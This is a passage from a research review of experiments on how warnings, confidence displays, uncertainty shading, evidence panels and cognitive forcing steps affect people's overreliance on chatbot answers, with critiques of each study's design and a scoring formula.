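The fall may have been larger for some subjects than for others. Participants also rated how comfortable they would feel using a language model and an ordinary web search for each kind of task. The cards moved their preference towards search by about 0.3 standard deviations for medical questions and for advice on living with a condition, but by only 0.07 for companionship and 0.11 for healthy living. This would make sense if people worried most about factual errors that could hurt them. But the margins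 of error overlap, so the cards may have had a similar effect on every task.

The study didn't compare right answers with wrong ones, so it can't show whether people became more selective about individual answers. A warning that only makes people accept fewer answers overall will tend to make their decisions worse when the model is usually right.

The cards also didn't make people more confident about when to use a language model. Their confidence averaged 3.85 out of 5 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. In written comments, many people said they would be cautious and verify important information, but they rarely said what they would check or how.

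Among participants who saw only the ordinary line, those who knew least about language models trusted them most. The cards lowered trust most among people who knew little about the models, which Zhou and colleagues interpret as a correction of excessive trust. That is plausible, but the analysis was exploratory and the knowledge test had only two questions.

Trusting chatbots less may not change how people read a particular text. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Spearing and others in which warnings that AI can be wrong lowered general trust in the system but did not reduce reliance on specific misleading articles.

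### Showing the model's confidence

A confidence display has an advantage over a general warning because it can vary from answer to answer. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) compared several such displays in an experiment with 5,151 US adults who used generative AI at least monthly.

Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Half of the possible answers were wrong. One recommended watering a snake plant daily and keeping it in direct sunlight, another found acceleration by multiplying force by mass instead of dividing, and the third gave five times the correct starting dose of a blood-pressure drug.

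Some participants saw only the answer. The others saw it with one of these displays:

- a label below the answer that gave the model's confidence as high or low
- the same information in a more noticeable chat bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of the sources
- source icons together with a sentence that expressed high or low confidence

The researchers paired high and low confidence with both right and wrong answers, so the experiment tests how people respond to a confidence display, including a misleading one. It does not test how much an accurate display would help.

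Participants who saw a high-confidence display rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, and those who saw a low-confidence display rated it at 3.62. In the same groups, right answers averaged 3.77 and wrong answers 3.62, so a display unrelated to accuracy changed ratings about as much as accuracy did. The researchers found no significant interaction between displayed confidence and accuracy, which suggests that high confidence made wrong answers more believable by about as much as right ones.

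The type of display mattered little. Answers with source icons averaged 3.79 for accuracy, and those with a bubble or percentage averaged 3.66, but no two displays differed significantly after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. People initially trusted the chatbot slightly less when it gave a percentage than when it showed a label or source icons.

The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right. Trust rose by an average of 0.45 points when the answer was right and fell by 1.42 when it was wrong, and the type of display no longer made a significant difference. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points among people who had seen a high-confidence display and by 0.41 among those who had seen a low-confidence one.

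Warren and colleagues conclude that people judge a confident error especially harshly, and that cautious displays may therefore be safer. But the high-confidence display had also raised people's opinion of the answer, so their trust may have fallen further when they learned the truth simply because it started higher. The trivia game with Marvin gives better evidence of lasting harm, because confident errors still affected players' choices many rounds later.

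People also disagree about what a confidence figure means. The researchers interviewed eight chatbot users, most of whom preferred percentages to labels. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or as how closely the answer matched its source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already "double-checked". Someone who reads "85% confident" that way has less reason to check than someone who reads it as a 15% chance of error.

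### Marking the doubtful parts

A single confidence score for a long answer doesn't show where the error might be, and readers often can't work this out for themselves. *U-Lens* (2026) reports that people had difficulty judging directly whether a piece of information was uncertain. They looked for conflicts with what they already knew about the subject, but if they knew little, they came to doubt the text in general, and dense detail added to their feeling that some part of it must be wrong.

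Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more specific markings help. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, four right and four wrong. Participants could follow links in the answers or search the web before deciding. Everyone saw the same text, but with one of four displays:

- no information about uncertainty
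- a bar showing one uncertainty score for the whole answer
- a diagram of the argument with a score for each step
- red shading behind individual words, darker where the model was less certain

For the whole answer and the steps, the model estimated its own uncertainty. For single words, the researchers used the probabilities with which the model had generated the text. A model may build a word from several pieces. If the pieces have probabilities *p*₁ to *pₙ*, the word's uncertainty is

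1 − (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*)^(1/*n*)

A word made of two pieces with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 therefore has an uncertainty of 1 − √0.36, or 0.4.

The table shows the paper's estimates of how often people agreed with the model.

| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31 points |
| Score for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 22 points |
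| Score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30 points |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31 points |

Shading the doubtful words made people agree with the model about 6 points more often, whether its answers were right or wrong, so discernment stayed the same. Discernment was lowest with the single score, but the differences between displays were not statistically significant. No display significantly changed the time people took or the accuracy of their final answers, which ranged from 62% to 66%.

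People who saw the step-by-step diagram also followed fewer links and searched the web less than people who were shown no uncertainty information, and they reported relying more on the AI. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside help. But it did not make their judgments more accurate, so it may only have made further checking seem unnecessary.

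Shading some words could raise agreement if readers take the unshaded ones as safe. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for estimating the uncertainty of individual passages, warns against this inference. When a model gives the same false claim every time, methods that measure disagreement between its answers find very little uncertainty, so the most dangerous errors can appear unmarked.

Word probabilities also don't measure whether a claim is true. A model may split its probability between "about" and "roughly" while giving a high probability to the number that follows, and it may also give a high probability to a false name. Villavicencio and colleagues wanted to reproduce what current methods would show real users, so they didn't select answers for which the uncertainty estimates were good.

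Other experiments on highlighting give mixed results. Warren and colleagues describe one by Do and others that highlighted each part of an answer according to how factual it was. This made the answer easier to check and raised trust. Warren and colleagues also cite an experiment in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but led people to reject correct answers more often. Li and Aral found that highlighting a search answer to show the model's confidence lowered trust, whether that confidence was high or low.

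It may be better to highlight contradictions than improbable words, because readers can see for themselves that two figures conflict but can't check whether a word should have been highlighted. Kim and colleagues found that participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanations were inconsistent, and they suggest that software could detect and highlight inconsistencies.

### Changing the wording

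Designers can also express doubt in the wording of the answer. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, the confident gardening answer began by claiming that plant experts agreed, while the doubtful one ended by warning that few sources gave the same instructions. People who saw this wording with source icons rated the chatbot highest for providing enough information to judge accuracy, at 3.50 out of 5 compared with 3.34 for the bubble. But the researchers chose the wording without regard to whether the answer was right, so the higher rating does not show that people were better informed.

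Steyvers and colleagues found that readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the explanation's wording matched the model's confidence. A product that does this needs a usable estimate of that confidence, which Ibrahim and colleagues describe as harder to compute for language models than for earlier prediction software.

Designers who suspect that polish itself misleads people could make the prose plainer without adding expressions of uncertainty. None of these experiments tested that. Plainer prose would probably lower trust in right and wrong answers alike unless it also made the claims easier to examine, for example by putting each one in its own short sentence.

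### Showing how much evidence supports a text

Provenance Density, a display designed by Zhang and colleagues, directs readers to the evidence for a text. A panel beside the text shows how many of its claims have support and names some of the sources. A well-supported text might be rated "High / Verified", with all five of its claims verified.

Zhang and colleagues asked 81 people to read three short academic summaries, on silk, matcha tea and quantum computing, and rate how factual each was from 0 to 10. Some summaries were true, and others were polished fabrications of the same length and tone, such as a history of silk that began under an emperor of a fictional Hua Dynasty. Each person saw one summary with no signal, one with a "Made with AI" banner and one with the evidence panel.

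| Display | False summaries | True summaries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 | 6.70 | 1.66 |
| Evidence panel | 3.93 | 8.08 | 4.15 |

Without a signal, people rated the false summaries slightly higher than the true ones, a difference that could be due to chance. With the evidence panel, they rated true summaries 4.15 points higher than false ones.

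The researchers had set the panel by hand to always show strong evidence for true summaries and none for false ones, because they wanted to know whether people would use a correct signal. They acknowledge that the result is therefore an upper limit on what the panel could do with real software.

The design also makes it hard to separate the effect of the display from that of the topic. The only true summary without a signal was about quantum computing, while the false ones were about silk and matcha. If people find quantum computing harder to believe, this could hide some of their ability to tell truth from fabrication. The only false summary with the evidence panel was about matcha. The 4.15-point gap is large enough that topic probably doesn't explain most of it, but its exact size is uncertain.

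### How the score works

To replace the hand-set panel, Zhang and colleagues wrote software that gives a text *T* a score between 0 and 1:

*D*(*T*) = (1 − *P*) × tanh[ (1/5) × Σ (*S*_c)^1.2 ]

The sum runs over the claims in the text, and *S*_c is the support for claim *c*. The software computes the score as follows:

1. A language model splits the text into separate factual claims.
2. The software runs a web search for each claim and takes the top three results.
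3. Each result gets a reputation value. Government sites, universities, Wikipedia and major news outlets get 1, sites such as Reddit get 0.1, and all others get 0.5.
4. The software finds the share of the claim's capitalised words that appear in the result, cubes this share and multiplies it by the reputation value. Cubing sharply reduces the value of a partial match, since a share of one half becomes one eighth.
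5. It adds up the results for each claim to get *S*_c. The power of 1.2 gives extra credit to a claim with several good sources.
6. The function tanh turns the total into a number below 1, rising quickly at first and then levelling off.
7. The model answers the original question five times, and *P* is the share of the ten possible pairs of answers that contradict each other.

Suppose a text makes five claims, and for each one the search finds one top-rated page that contains all the right names. Each claim then has a support of 1, so the total is 5, and tanh(5/5) is about 0.76. If two of the ten pairs of answers contradict each other, the final score is 0.8 × 0.76, or about 0.61.

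The formula adds up the support without dividing by the number of claims, so despite its name, it doesn't measure density in the ordinary sense. If the writer added five invented claims for which the search found nothing, the score would still be 0.61, as long as the model's repeated answers agreed as often as before. Adding five more supported claims would raise it to about 0.77. A long text can therefore score well even if half of it is false.

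The matching step checks only whether a page contains the same names as a claim, not whether it agrees with the claim. A page that mentioned both Osorno and Peru would count as full support for the false claim that the city of Osorno is in Peru, even if the page put Osorno in Chile.

### How well the software found errors

Zhang and colleagues tested the software on 200 answers from GPT-4o mini, 150 to questions that invite common misconceptions and 50 about recent events. GPT-4o labeled 41 of the answers as containing false content. The table shows how well the software ranked right answers above wrong ones, measured by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing.

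| Measure | All answers | Common misconceptions | Recent events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full score | 0.535 | 0.577 | 0.716 |
| Evidence alone | 0.470 | 0.537 | 0.284 |
| Agreement between answers alone | 0.601 | 0.592 | 0.918 |

Over all 200 answers, the full score was barely better than guessing, and the evidence part alone was no better than guessing. Many web pages repeat popular misconceptions, so a search can easily find apparent support for one. Checking whether the model contradicted itself worked somewhat better, but it can't catch a mistake the model makes every time.

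The high figures for recent events are weak evidence because only three of those answers were false. GPT-4o also had to judge them without reference answers, so some of its labels may be wrong.

The software took an average of 17 seconds to check an answer about recent events and 26 seconds for the others. That is too slow for ordinary conversation, although a chatbot could run the check in the background or when the user asks.

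### Making the reader think first

A cognitive forcing function interrupts readers and requires some thought before they can continue, whereas readers may ignore warnings and displays. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, might have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the obvious one. Software could delay the AI's advice or ask the user to justify a decision.

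Zana Buçinca and colleagues brought the method to AI advice in an influential 2021 study, before chatbots were common. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), forcing steps in that study reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people often found the most effective steps frustrating or cumbersome. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) also reports that the gains often came with lower usability and satisfaction.

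Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing steps with a language model. Their 214 participants reviewed five pieces of office writing, each with a plan GPT-4o had made and a draft based on it. Three plans contained a deliberate error, which carried over into the draft. Before the final review, one group had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan. Another had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different. A third did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

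People who examined assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those who considered changes to the plan accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the group with no exercise. The study's main comparison therefore doesn't show that either exercise was better than none.

The paper's second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, exactly reversed the four groups' order for accuracy. In this analysis, people who examined assumptions had less than half the odds of giving accurate feedback compared with the group that had no exercise. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless describe the two orders as consistent, so they may have coded accuracy backwards in one of the analyses. Examining assumptions helped considerably if the mistake is in the second analysis, but it may have done harm if there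 is no mistake.

The exercise on assumptions did not increase the mental effort participants reported. Participants found the other exercise more helpful, although it had the highest rate of overreliance. A company that chose between the two by asking its users could easily choose the one with more overreliance.

Careful checking also takes time, as it did for the programmers who caught faulty assertions. Welzel and Vincent describe research by Vasconcelos and others suggesting that people rely less on AI advice when checking it takes less effort than solving the problem themselves. Easier checks may therefore achieve some of what a forcing step does, with less annoyance.

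Welzel and Vincent designed a gentler interruption, a writing tool that shows people how closely their text resembles the AI's suggestions. In a trial with four people, the tool seemed to make them more aware of what they had borrowed. The trial didn't measure whether they became better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, and greater awareness of borrowing could make people rely less on both.

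Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* that forcing steps can also make people reject good advice. They propose intervening only when someone seems to be relying too heavily on a chatbot. They recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people using a chatbot that gave some planted falsehoods. People who repeated more of the falsehoods tended to skip the task instructions, copy whole passages and return often to the chatbot's answers. Those who repeated fewer read the task carefully and edited what they pasted. A tool could interrupt only users who behave like the first group, but Liu and colleagues haven't tested whether this would help.

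### Wrong signals and ignored signals

The reasoning about selective hedges also applies to displays. With two settings, such as high and low confidence, the gain in discernment is roughly

gain = (*a* − *b*) × *r*

where *a* and *b* are the shares of right and wrong answers that get the favourable setting, and *r* is how much more readers believe an answer when they see that setting.

A general warning fails because *a* − *b* is zero, so any gain has to come from extra checking.

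Readers also mostly ignored the confidence displays that Warren and colleagues tested. Showing high rather than low confidence raised ratings by only about 0.15 points on a five-point scale (*r*). Even if every right answer had come with high confidence and every wrong one with low confidence, the gap in ratings between right and wrong answers would have grown only from about 0.15 to 0.30 points. However, readers saw just one answer from an unfamiliar chatbot, so they had no chance to learn whether its confidence predicted its accuracy. Players who got feedback in the game with Marvin responded much more strongly to wording that was always right.

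Readers responded strongly to the evidence panel, so *r* may have been as high as 4.15 points out of 10, but the gain would be small if inaccurate software controlled the panel. If software with an AUC of 0.535 gave the correct setting to 53.5% of true texts and 53.5% of false ones, *a* − *b* would be only 0.07, and the gain would fall from 4.15 points to about 0.3. Readers would also see the favourable setting beside nearly half of the false texts, and would probably believe those texts more than if there were no panel.

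Shading words by probability seems to fail because the probabilities are a poor guide to which claims are false, and because readers who saw the shading became more willing to agree instead of more careful.

Even informative links to sources can fail because people don't open them. Most participants in the experiment with Theta never opened one. Warren and colleagues' interviewees wanted the relevant excerpt next to the claim, so that checking would take less effort. *Show me the evidence*, a fact-checking experiment that put the evidence on the same screen, suggests that this could work, although it did not isolate the effect of the layout.

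Forcing steps give readers no new information about whether an answer is accurate, so their usefulness depends on what readers can work out or look up. That may be enough to spot a bad assumption in a writing plan, but is less likely to be for a hard medical question. One participant in the study by Villavicencio and colleagues reported checking carefully with web searches and feeling very confident, but got only half the answers right.
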